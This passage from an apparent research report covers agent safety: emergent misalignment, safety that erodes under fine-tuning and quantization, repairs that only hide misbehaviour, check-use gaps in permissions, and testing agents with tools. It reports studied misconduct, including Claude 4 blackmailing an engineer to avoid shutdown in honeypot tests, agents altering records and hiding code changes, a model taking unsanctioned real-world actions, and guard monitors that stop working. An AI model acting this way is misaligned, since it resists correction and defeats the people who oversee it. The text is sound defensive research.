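Refusal tests can also miss emergent misalignment, an effect in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards the model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, claiming for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

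The 20% comes from eight selected questions, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the rate was 6% on a broader set of 48. That is still a lot for a model whose developer only meant to change how it writes code. These models kept refusing openly harmful requests, so a developer who reran only the refusal tests would have found nothing wrong.

Work in 2026 has helped explain the effect, though researchers still disagree about it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces it to a pattern of internal activity, a kind of persona, that the model already has before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an unmodified model produced them at rates of up to 45.4%. This is fairly strong evidence because the intervention works in both directions.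 *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still treats the question as open, because each rival explanation is supported by results from a different mix of models and data. It also warns that a single misalignment rate does not show what kind of misbehaviour the training produced.

It is also unclear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and the problem was concentrated in models above 200 billion parameters. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would help, because in their runs the model was still improving at the coding task after misalignment had started to grow. The results may differ because the models and training settings did. A developer can find out whether early stopping works for their model by saving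 several checkpoints during fine-tuning and testing all of them, not only the last.

### The ToolEmu study

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected to find the same erosion in tool-using agents but found much less of it. The study uses ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. A careful agent would check the records and ask the user for the dose, but one of the models guessed it.

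Plaut started with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. All four scored poorly on safety, mostly because they acted at the first opportunity, so they had little safe behaviour for further training to weaken. Plaut therefore first trained them to behave safely, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses to the same task. A second round of DPO then rewarded helpfulness alone. Plaut used half of the tasks for training and the other half for testing. The scores that guided the training came from one model, and the test scores came from another.

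The 84% in the headline result is an average of this ratio:

persistence = (safety after both rounds − safety after helpfulness training only) ÷ (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

As an invented example, suppose a model scores 1.2 on safety after helpfulness training alone and 2.4 after safety training alone. A persistence of 84% means that a model given safety training and then helpfulness training keeps 84% of that 1.2-point difference and scores about 2.2. Persistence ranged from 64% to 105% across the four models and two training settings, and anything over 100% is probably noise. When helpfulness training came first, later safety training removed nearly all of its gains, so training doesn't persist simply because it came first.

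Plaut sees the study as opening a new line of analysis, not contradicting the earlier work, and this seems right. The chat studies measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, while ToolEmu mostly measures how carefully it carries out acceptable ones. Plaut suggests that safety and helpfulness overlap more in that setting, since an agent that looks up the right dose before acting scores well on both. The helpfulness data also came from the same kind of task as the safety data, whereas Alpaca has little to do with the refusals it weakened.

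Part of the conflict also comes from how the change is calculated. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1%, while training on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 80.0%. If the 80.0% rate represents a model with its safety training removed, the harmless fine-tuning preserved (80.0 − 16.1) ÷ (80.0 − 0.3), or about 80%, of the safety. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different standing instructions. Still, the same model can be described as keeping most of its safety or as giving harmful answers about fifty times as often. The second description matters more for an agent that can delete files or spend money.

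The study covers only one benchmark and small models, and Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was just ineffective. It gives a developer some reason to expect that an agent trained to ask before acting will keep most of that habit after being tuned for speed, but the developer still has to measure how often the agent now fails to ask.

### Further RL, compression and changed monitors

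Evidence on reinforcement learning (RL) is mixed. Latif and colleagues tested published checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 on a set of harmful requests. In one branch, the unsafe rate fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose again with DPO, and ended at 3.9% after RL. When the developers applied RL directly to the base model, the rate depended heavily on what they rewarded, from 10.3% in the version trained to follow instructions to 55.7% in the one labelled "General". In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that improvements from their safety training lasted through a later round of RL and even grew. Their RL tasks targeted harmlessness, though, so the result is limited evidence about RL that rewards only finished work. At OpenAI, a research model probed its surroundings more often as its RL run went on. Test results from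 before a long RL run are therefore best treated as out of date, for ability as well as behaviour.

Compression is easy to overlook as a modification because it involves no training. Developers often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six small models in a range of formats. In 7 of the 11 cases that used two popular four-bit methods, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Formats with five or more bits changed refusals by less than three points, as scored by the study's automated judge.

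Compression can also damage some behaviors more than others. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that a four-bit version of Qwen3-4B went along with deceptive requests 53.7% of the time, up from 42.7%, while its score on a test of truthfulness barely changed. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that 6% to 21% of previously unbiased answers became biased at three bits, even though a general measure of language quality got only slightly worse in the most robust model. The remedy, though tedious, is to run the safety tests on the compressed file that will go into service.

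A monitor is often a model too, and developers fine-tune it for the same reasons. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) studied guard models, which screen what goes into and comes out of an agent. Fine-tuning on harmless data from a specialist field erased the internal boundary between harmful and harmless inputs, and in one case the guard stopped refusing anything. A modified training method brought refusals back to 75%. If an agent's good record came from runs in which the old guard blocked its mistakes, that record no longer applies once the guard is changed. Similarly, a detection rate measured on the old agent's misbehaviour may not apply to a retrained agent that misbehaves differently.

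### Restoring safety by further training

If a modification has weakened a model's safety, the developer can try to restore it with further training. Latif and colleagues used this approach on VibeThinker-3B, a small open model tuned for mathematical and other reasoning. Their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores each copy's answers, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. It also applies a constant pull back towards the starting weights, which protects the model's other abilities. The training needed only 30 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. The scoring rewarded helpful answers to the harmless ones.

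During training, the model also received a written instruction to assess each request and refuse to help with harm. Without this guardrail, the model might answer some difficult prompts unsafely every time, leaving no safe answers to reward. The researchers removed the guardrail for the final test because people who download an open model may not include it. Removing it also made it easier to tell whether the weights had improved, since a good score with the guardrail in place could come from the instruction instead.

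On 200 harmful prompts with eight answers each, the unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% of the model VibeThinker was built from. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the improvement in safety was too small to distinguish from chance. These results are encouraging but preliminary, because they come from a single training run, the same Claude model graded both the training and the test, and the researchers had checked earlier attempts against the same test prompts. They also didn't measure whether the model now refuses too many harmless requests. About one answer in ten was still unsafe, and the test gave the model no tools.

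For the coding agent, a sensible version of this test would run the repaired model with and without its reminder to ask about new packages. The run with the reminder shows how the agent will behave when deployed. Comparing the two runs shows how much that behavior depends on the reminder, which somebody may later edit.

### Training against the failure that occurred

After an incident, the obvious repair is to train the model on many practice tasks like the one it handled badly. For the coding agent, these would be tasks where a tempting but unreviewed package would make failing tests pass. There is a good case for this because the developer knows that the failure happens, can easily produce more examples, and can hardly leave it unfixed. Kutasov and colleagues think that direct training is sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore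 its rules).

Anthropic found that Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to prevent their own shutdown. This was a honeypot test, which tempts a model with a forbidden shortcut that is actually harmless and monitored. Researchers later generated similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the shortcut. Misbehaviour across three honeypot tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts reduced it to about 1%.

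Training the model on artificial honeypots repaired its behaviour by the usual standard, but did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit covering other situations. A different dataset, in which the assistant used no tools and advised users facing ethical dilemmas, matched the best honeypot result with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did best on the audit. The same pattern appeared in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the artificial honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

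Kutasov and colleagues explain this by a gap in the original training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools, so the model had learned too little about how to behave as an agent, and blackmail was one symptom. Training against blackmail treated only that symptom, and it made the blackmail test less useful because a low score no longer showed much about the model's behaviour elsewhere. The argument that direct training "targets the known cause" therefore assumes that developers know the cause, but after an incident they often know what the agent did and can only guess why.

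Anthropic has since searched more widely for misconduct in simulated workplaces and documented agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These cases show that many other scenarios still need checking after a model improves on one. They don't prove that the tendency behind the blackmail survived, because they involve new situations.

A repair may also hide the bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. This mostly worked, and misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the original training data, a small share, 0.41%, were still misaligned, compared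 with none from a model that had never seen the insecure code.

The effect was much larger when the bad and good examples were mixed from the start. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the plain questions and 22.3% of the time with the coding cue. The model had learned to behave differently in different contexts, and the standard test covered only one of them. Nothing in these results suggests that it was trying to deceive anyone. A developer could also teach concealment more directly by penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it, which is why Anthropic altered its escape classifier for use in training.

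### Telling a repair from a disguise

The most useful evidence for telling a real repair from a narrow or hidden one would come from testing the model on held-out situations that share the suspected cause but look different, written by people who haven't seen the repair data. For the coding agent, the suspected cause might be that it will do almost anything to make a failing test pass. The held-out tasks would then give it chances to delete the test, switch off a security check or borrow a colleague's password. If it stops fetching packages but starts deleting tests, the training has stopped one behaviour without removing the tendency behind it.

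The developer should also put details of the original incident, such as the project layout, error message or style of instruction, back into otherwise ordinary tasks. If bad behaviour returns only with those details, the repair has not removed it, and a cue can still trigger it. If the model fails in 0.41% of runs, a developer needs about 730 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, assuming the runs contain the right cue, so ten clean replays of the incident would be very weak evidence that the repair worked.

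Finally, the developer can test the diagnosis itself. Kutasov and colleagues describe proposing a cause, then running experiments on it, for example by training with and without a suspect set of tasks. They look for a remedy that improves a held-out test, and only then apply it to a full-scale run, where they watch for unexpected effects. If removing the suspect tasks eliminates both the original failure and related failures in the held-out test, the diagnosis is probably right. If only the original failure disappears, the developer has learned that the agent no longer fetches unreviewed packages in situations like the first one. That may justify returning its internet permission for a short list of approved addresses, with a person approving each new package, but not its access to the live product, where the same eagerness to finish could cause a different kind of damage.

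## Changes between the check and the use

Working out which test results still hold after a modification only helps if somebody knows about the modification. Suppose the coding agent passes all its tests on Friday, a colleague changes it on Saturday, and it gets its internet permission back on Monday. Friday's results do not cover Saturday's change. In computer security, this fault is called time of check to time of use (TOCTOU), and the interval in which it can happen is the check-use gap.

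### The file that changes after the check

In the classic case, a program with wide privileges handles files for ordinary users. A user gives it a file name, and the program checks that this user may read the file. The user then replaces the file with a link of the same name to a confidential file, which the program opens. Each step works as the programmer intended, but the name refers to a different file after the check. GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists 1,412 vulnerabilities of this type.

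*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two long-standing defences. A program can get a handle to the file early and use it for every later step, so that changing which file the name points to has no effect. The operating system can also combine the check and the use in a single operation, which leaves no time for a swap.

A check justifies a later use only if nothing relevant changes in between. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as relevant. For the file, it is whatever the name refers to. For an agent, it can be a page of well-meant instructions that nobody considered a change.

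### Measurements in language-model agents

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of this fault in language-model agents. An agent that reads a calendar, spends two seconds deciding and then books a meeting relies on the calendar staying the same. Lilienthal and Hong started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, office and chat tools. They removed the tasks about prompt injection and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then read the correct sequence of calls for each task and marked the task as vulnerable if one call read something and a later call depended on it not having changed. Of the 66 tasks, 56 met this definition, which does not require anyone to have exploited the gap.

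They tried three countermeasures on an agent that ran on GPT-4o:

- Prompt rewriting rephrases the user's request to discourage the agent from checking early and acting late. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring uses GPT-4o to label every pair of tools that could form a risky check and use, and halts the agent before it completes such a pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference sequences, but only 14% in the sequences that the agent itself planned.
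- Tool fusing joins two risky calls into one, so that the model has no time to deliberate between them. In the chat environment it cut the average interval from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the interval fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The 12% seems inconsistent with a hand count that found 55 of 66 plans vulnerable. The monitor probably did the counting, because 14% of 55 is about 8, and 8 out of 66 is 12%. If so, the improvement is about three tasks, and most of the vulnerable runs were not counted. The shorter interval is more convincing, though it applies only to pairs of tools that the monitor recognised.

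Jiang and colleagues followed this up by testing ten open-source web-browsing agents on nine constructed test cases and five real websites, where the pages changed while the agent was deciding what to do. In one case the user asked for a ticket costing no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it. All ten agents failed on at least one type of change. Agents that picked out a button by its identity rather than its position on the screen often coped when an advertisement shifted the layout. They still failed when the price changed, because the same button now bought a ticket over the user's limit. The researchers' remedy is to monitor the page while the agent plans and cancel the action if anything relevant has changed. This shortens the gap between the check and the action from seconds to about a tenth of a second.

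In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers and found only two on this fault. Rashidi also argues that research on the security of agents' tool connections deals with the same problem under another name.

### From seconds to weeks

These experiments concern gaps of a few seconds within one task. When a developer restores a permission, the check is a set of tests and the use is every later session, so the gap can last for weeks and recurs with each session.

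In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ask whether a permission should survive a change to an agent's model, instructions, memory, tools or safeguards. They describe reusing the old decision as related to the TOCTOU fault. Their argument is formal, without measurements, and concerns permissions that a working agent already holds. Applying it to permissions that a developer has withdrawn and wants to return requires a small inference.

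### A different model or tool behind the same name

The simplest way for a check to miss a change is for the developer to test one version and serve another. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three changes, including a new default for how much the model reasons and an instruction to write less. At first, neither its staff's own use nor its test suite reproduced the problem. This was partly because staff were using different builds from the public, InfoQ (2026) reports, and partly because one of the faults appeared only in stale sessions. The changes reduced quality, not safety, but a test for forbidden actions would be just as uninformative if run on the wrong build.

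Tools change too, often without notice. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets anyone publish a server, which is a program that offers tools to agents. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the protocol's whole public registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had silently changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In addition, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registered name, and the protocol does not notify existing users of such moves.

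Many of the silent changes are surely harmless, since a rewritten description counts as a change. But the census also misses the changes that matter most here, which are changes to tool definitions, the text that tells a model what a tool does and how to call it. The registry doesn't record these definitions, so a server could alter them without leaving any trace in the data. Popularity was only weakly related to security, so choosing a well-known tool is not much of a safeguard.

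### What earlier runs leave behind

Even if the model and tools match the tested versions, the agent may start work in an environment that still contains what its predecessor left behind, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Credentials are especially easy to miss. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that an access token may have been used to create another token or start a background job that no longer depends on the first one. In that case, cancelling the original token doesn't cancel the new token or stop the job.

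*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model inherits work that has already gone wrong. Its benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, has 20 simulated workplace scenarios, such as a software release, a refund or a message about a patient. In each scenario, the agent has two tools for looking things up, a third that does harm and a fourth that resolves the matter safely.

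The researchers gave a harmful request to a version of Qwen-27B with weakened refusals. That model read the task, made two harmless look-ups and issued the harmful tool call. The researchers froze the session before the call ran. They then gave the session to a second model, presented as its own history, with only the instruction "Continue". A protected log recorded which prohibited actions the second model carried out itself. For comparison, they also gave each model an ordinary version of the task and, separately, the harmful request directly.

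| Second model | Harm on ordinary task | Harm after direct request | Harm after inherited session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Qwen already completed so many of the harmful requests when it received them directly that its rate could rise little further. GLM-5.3 refused or failed to carry out four in five of the direct requests, but completed more than half of them when they looked like its own unfinished work (last two columns). A test of direct requests would therefore give too favourable a picture of how an agent behaves when it resumes a paused session.

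The researchers also tested shortened versions of the inherited sessions. DeepSeek did no harm when given roughly a quarter, half or three quarters of a session, but harm rose to 85% with the full session, which included the pending call. For GLM-5.3-flash, all six harmful outcomes came from the 22 shortened sessions that ended on a complete tool call, and none came from the other 38. An unfinished action seems riskier to inherit than a long stretch of reasoning. DeepSeek's harmless results are only limited evidence of safety, because it never completed the task safely in the shortened sessions and instead timed out or left the matter unresolved.

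The samples are small, with one run per scenario and condition. Zero harm in 20 ordinary tasks is compatible with a true harm rate of almost 14%. The inherited history also contained an openly harmful request, and a single model wrote all the histories. The experiment is therefore quite good evidence against resuming an interrupted session after an incident, but much weaker evidence about an agent that comes across its predecessor's notes. Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent needs fresh authorization when it resumes work, because a plan in its history is not permission.

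The researchers also audited public test set-ups and found that supposedly separate runs were sometimes connected. In one common configuration, they passed a message between two containers (isolated packages of software) over a shared default network. In another, one attempt could overwrite the results of the next. So a team that empties the agent's own folder may leave a shared folder untouched.

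### Approvals that outlive their reasons

An approval can also become outdated even when nobody has changed the agent or its surroundings. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that moves from editing and testing to publishing its work. The model, harness and tools are exactly the same, but publishing has much larger consequences. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the general problem authorization decay and notes that a call that is valid at the first step of a task may be invalid at the fiftieth.

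*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that withdraws permissions as soon as their purpose ends. In the paper's running example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to a second. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test. The system grants access to the second file when the agent asks for it and withdraws that access when the tests pass. The system rejected all ten later attempts to reuse an expired permission, while an otherwise identical system without withdrawal allowed all ten. This difference follows almost directly from the design. The more useful finding is that both systems completed the tasks equally well in these small tests.

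Test evidence can similarly stop applying when conditions change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies to the current situation. A trading agent may have passed its tests last week in a calm market. If the market then becomes very volatile, the results are still genuine and recent, but they no longer support letting the agent trade alone. Likewise, the coding agent's month of good behaviour on three small projects does not apply to a fourth that holds customer records.

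### Tying an approval to a version

The first remedy is to record exactly what the approval covers. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the string, so comparing two fingerprints shows whether two files are the same. The developer stores fingerprints of the weights, the harness, the tool definitions and the safeguards with the approval, and refuses to start the agent if any of the current files doesn't match its stored fingerprint.

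*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check that the model, the pinned tools and the standing instructions match the approved build before the agent runs. The check has only been simulated, and it does not cover the container or the machine underneath. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a more thorough check for AI used to review funding applications. The processor itself measures the software, weights, prompt template and settings and signs the result, which an outside verifier compares with a published list. This makes it harder for the operator to misreport what is running, but it requires special hardware. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) argues that hardware checks of the model alone would miss new tools an agent has acquired, so the tool list needs its own fingerprint.

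The main drawback of exact matching is false alarms. Zhang and Zhang note that it detects every change to the files it covers and rejects many harmless ones. They suggest listing in advance the kinds of change that do not invalidate an approval. Such a list saves work but reintroduces human judgement, and people are poor at guessing which edits are harmless. A short list, limited to changes that cannot affect the model or the permission rules, seems safest.

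Fingerprints also miss some problems. If a tool is a thin local program that calls a remote service, the service can change while the local file stays the same. Nor can a matching fingerprint reveal that a model behaves differently when tested, because the same model is used during and after testing.

### Expiry and a second check

Making approvals expire limits the damage from undetected changes, though it offers no protection against a change on the first day until the approval runs out. Expiry can depend on a calendar date, a number of sessions or an event such as the end of a task. Combining these is better than using a date alone, since a task can finish long before its token expires. Expiry also burdens the people who have to renew approvals. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that asking too often wears people out and leads them to grant broad "remember my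 approval" permissions, which defeats the purpose of expiry.

The developer should therefore check again at the moment of use. Shajari's design gives each state of an agent's authority a version number. Suppose an agent receives approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, and the version number changes to 42. When the order reaches the gateway, the software that carries out actions, the gateway rejects it because version 41 is out of date. Shajari has tested this in one simulated trading system. The same rule would stop a package download that the coding agent had queued before its developer withdrew internet access.

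A second check adds some delay and another component that can fail. It works only if every action passes through the gateway, and a small gap remains between the last check and the action's effect. If an action takes three days, a check at the start soon goes out of date, so the gateway has to repeat it while the action runs.

### Clearing leftover state

Before the first new session, the developer should deal with what the old sessions left behind. A workable order is to copy everything for the investigators, stop queued jobs, cancel all credentials, including any derived from the originals, and then build a new workspace from a trusted source. The agent should start a new session and never resume the interrupted one. If its saved memory is too useful to discard, someone has to read it before the agent uses it and remove any plans or instructions they cannot account for.

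Wu and colleagues suggest a simple test of whether runs are separate. One run writes a fresh marker, and the team tries to read it from another run, including a later one. If they can read it, the two runs still share something. The test covers only the routes that somebody tries, and it can't detect notes left on a public website or inside another company's service. Clearing everything also deletes legitimate work, such as what the agent had learned about an unusual project, but after a serious incident that loss is usually worth accepting.

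### When another company serves the model

Many developers build agents on models they access over the internet, without ever seeing the weights. For them, the nearest substitute for a fingerprint is version pinning. Providers often offer a model under both a general name, such as "gpt-4o", and dated versions, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". *LLM Code Smells* (2026) advises always using a dated version and recording it with each run, because the provider can change the weights, prompts or filters behind the general name without any change in the developer's code.

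Pinning a model version relies on the provider to keep that version unchanged. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and detected 37 likely changes across 29 of them. Their method sends the letter "x" and asks for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Those probabilities vary slightly from request to request, so a statistical test compares their averages over time. In experiments, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

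The method needs access to the probabilities, which only 23% of the services on one large marketplace provided. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses ordinary text output instead and costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods. Neither method distinguishes a new model from new server software or shows whether the change affects safety. An alarm is a reason to suspend the permission and rerun the relevant tests. A developer that pins a model version misses the provider's safety fixes until it moves to a newer version and tests again.

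### One approval record for the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent's developer has finished its repairs and wants to return one permission, access to approved internet addresses. An approval record for it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permission | Download packages from two approved addresses for three internal projects; a person approves each new package |
| Model | Fingerprint of the compressed weights file that will run in service |
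| Harness | Fingerprints of the instructions, rule files, skills and routing code; approval mode set to Review |
| Tools | Fingerprint of the download tool; the list of addresses |
| Safeguards | Versions of the sandbox, the monitor and the approval rule |
| Evidence | Dated results from the replayed incident and the held-out tests, with the fields on which each result depends |
| Starting state | New workspace and passwords, empty memory, no queued jobs |
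| Changes it survives | Edits to comments in the routing code |
| Expiry | 30 days, 200 sessions or the first unreviewed download, whichever comes first |

Calculating the fingerprint of a very large weights file takes a while, so the server does this when it loads the model. The gateway compares the small files and settings at every download.

On day 4 a colleague adds a line to a rule file, telling the agent to prefer the newest version of every package. At the next download the gateway finds a mismatch and refuses the request. The evidence field shows that the package tests depend on the rule files but the sandbox tests don't, so the team reruns only the package tests and issues a second record. On day 5 the gateway rejects a download that the agent queued under the first record because it carries the old number, and the agent has to ask again. People who use this system will typically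 run into annoying interruptions like these, even when there has been no misbehaviour.

On day 20 somebody takes over an approved package and replaces its contents without changing its name or version. The address is still on the list and every fingerprint in the record still matches, so the download goes through. The team could have prevented this by also storing a fingerprint of each approved package, but every update would then need a new approval. Even then, the person who approves an update may not notice what is wrong with it.

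The record gives no access to the live product. The developer could grant that permission through the scheme in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), in which an agent needs three signed statements before each deployment, from the automated tests, the code review and the security scan. Each statement names one deployment and has an expiry time, so the agent cannot use Tuesday's clean scan to release Thursday's code.

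## Testing a model with tools before granting them

The coding agent's approval record has a field for test evidence, but good evidence is hard to get. If the team tests the agent without internet access, it sees only what the agent writes about downloading packages, which may not match what the agent does when it can download them. Testing with internet access means granting the permission before the team has the evidence to decide on it, and whatever the agent does during the test has real effects.

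The Hugging Face breach and Claude Mythos 5's July incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both happened during tests. The AISI task was a security puzzle in a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team found out when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in these tests.

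### What text-only tests miss

Testing the agent only in conversation would avoid the problem if the agent acted as it talks. In March 2026, Yu, Carroll and Bentley tested this assumption in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They gave two older open models the same requests in two versions of a simulated bank, which limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. In one version the models could only write a reply, and in the other they could also make transfers. None of the requests was an attack, but the researchers varied the framing and recorded how often each model broke the rules or tried to.

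| Framing of the request | Llama 3.1 70B with tools | Mistral 7B with tools | Mistral 7B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% | 0% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Claims an administrator's authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Llama's text replies never broke the rules. When a user asked it to move $2,000 and called the transfer an internal correction, the text-only version refused and cited the limit, but the version with tools sent two payments of $1,000.

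The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The paper's abstract says both models complied perfectly in text, which does not match the 18% figures for Mistral in its results. In emergencies, Mistral broke the rules as often in text as with tools, so a text test would have given some warning. The experiment also covers only one task and two models well behind current ones.

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested four newer models in July on 400 scenarios with tools, from bank transfers to system administration. Without a guard, 10.6% of the 1,600 runs included an unsafe tool call. The rate was 21.5% for system administration and for work on files and databases, which is similar to a coding agent's usual work.

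The researchers then blocked tool calls whenever an automated check judged the model's text unsafe. This cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's unsafe rate from 8.0% to 2.4%, because that model tended not to act when it refused in writing. For the other three models, the text predicted the tool calls poorly. GPT-5.3's rate fell only from 16.8% to 14.0%. GPT-5.3 had also done better than GPT-5.2 when the researchers graded written answers, yet it made unsafe tool calls about twice as often. That comparison has two weaknesses. The grades for written answers covered matters such as inclusivity and citing sources, and OpenAI designed GPT-5.3 for coding with tools, so it may be more inclined to use them.

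Verma and colleagues found only one run among 1,600 unguarded runs in which a model refused in text but made the improper call anyway. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' findings, because they compared separate runs with and without tools, whereas Verma and colleagues looked for a contradiction within one run. Models that refuse in a chat mostly don't refuse once they have the tool. Someone who reads the coding agent's messages for signs of reluctance will therefore miss most of its unsafe actions, and has to read the tool calls themselves.

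### The first task of a session

Even a test with tools can mislead if it starts at an unrepresentative point in the session. In June 2026, Sun, Liu and Weng reported in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* that agents were least safe at the start of a session. They wrote 400 user requests for an agent to do something harmful with its tools, and set them in 16 simulated environments such as an email account and a file system. Each request came after 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 ordinary tasks unrelated to safety.

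All seven open models acted more safely after ordinary work, improving by 9 to 52 percentage points over 20 tasks. Llama 3.1 8B acted safely on 5.7% of threats at the start, 38.8% after one task and 57.8% after 20. The largest Gemma model rose from 82.9% to 91.8%. The models also improved at different speeds; the smallest Qwen model barely improved after one task and needed several.

Agents become less willing to commit fraud after ordinary tasks such as checking a bank balance, but it is not obvious why. Sun and colleagues suggest that a run of these tasks gradually activates the model's "agent persona", along with its caution. When they tested parts of the conversation separately, adding only the users' task requests to an otherwise empty history improved safety by 17 points on average, while adding only the agent's responses improved it by 8. The persona explanation is still a hypothesis,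 but the safety effect also appeared on two existing benchmarks, with average gains of 23 and 8 points.

This matters for an agent that has just been restarted, because clearing its memory and opening a new session returns it to the start of a session, where these models did worst. The team should include tests that begin with the difficult situation. It could also follow the researchers' advice and give the agent five to ten ordinary tasks before anything risky. This did not make the models less useful, as long as they actually carried out the tasks. If the team adopts this warm-up, the approval record should list it, because the warm-up becomes part of the system being tested.

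The result only partly applies here, because the threats were harmful requests from users, while the coding agent overreached on a legitimate request. Nobody has shown that ordinary work makes agents more careful about overreaching. Twenty short tasks also differ from a run lasting several days, where OpenAI found that models remembered their instructions less well. A sensible test plan covers both the first task and the late stages of a long run.

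### Emulated tools and sandboxed copies

The safest way to test an agent with tools is to have another language model emulate them, as in the ToolEmu benchmark, so nothing the agent tries has any effect outside the test.

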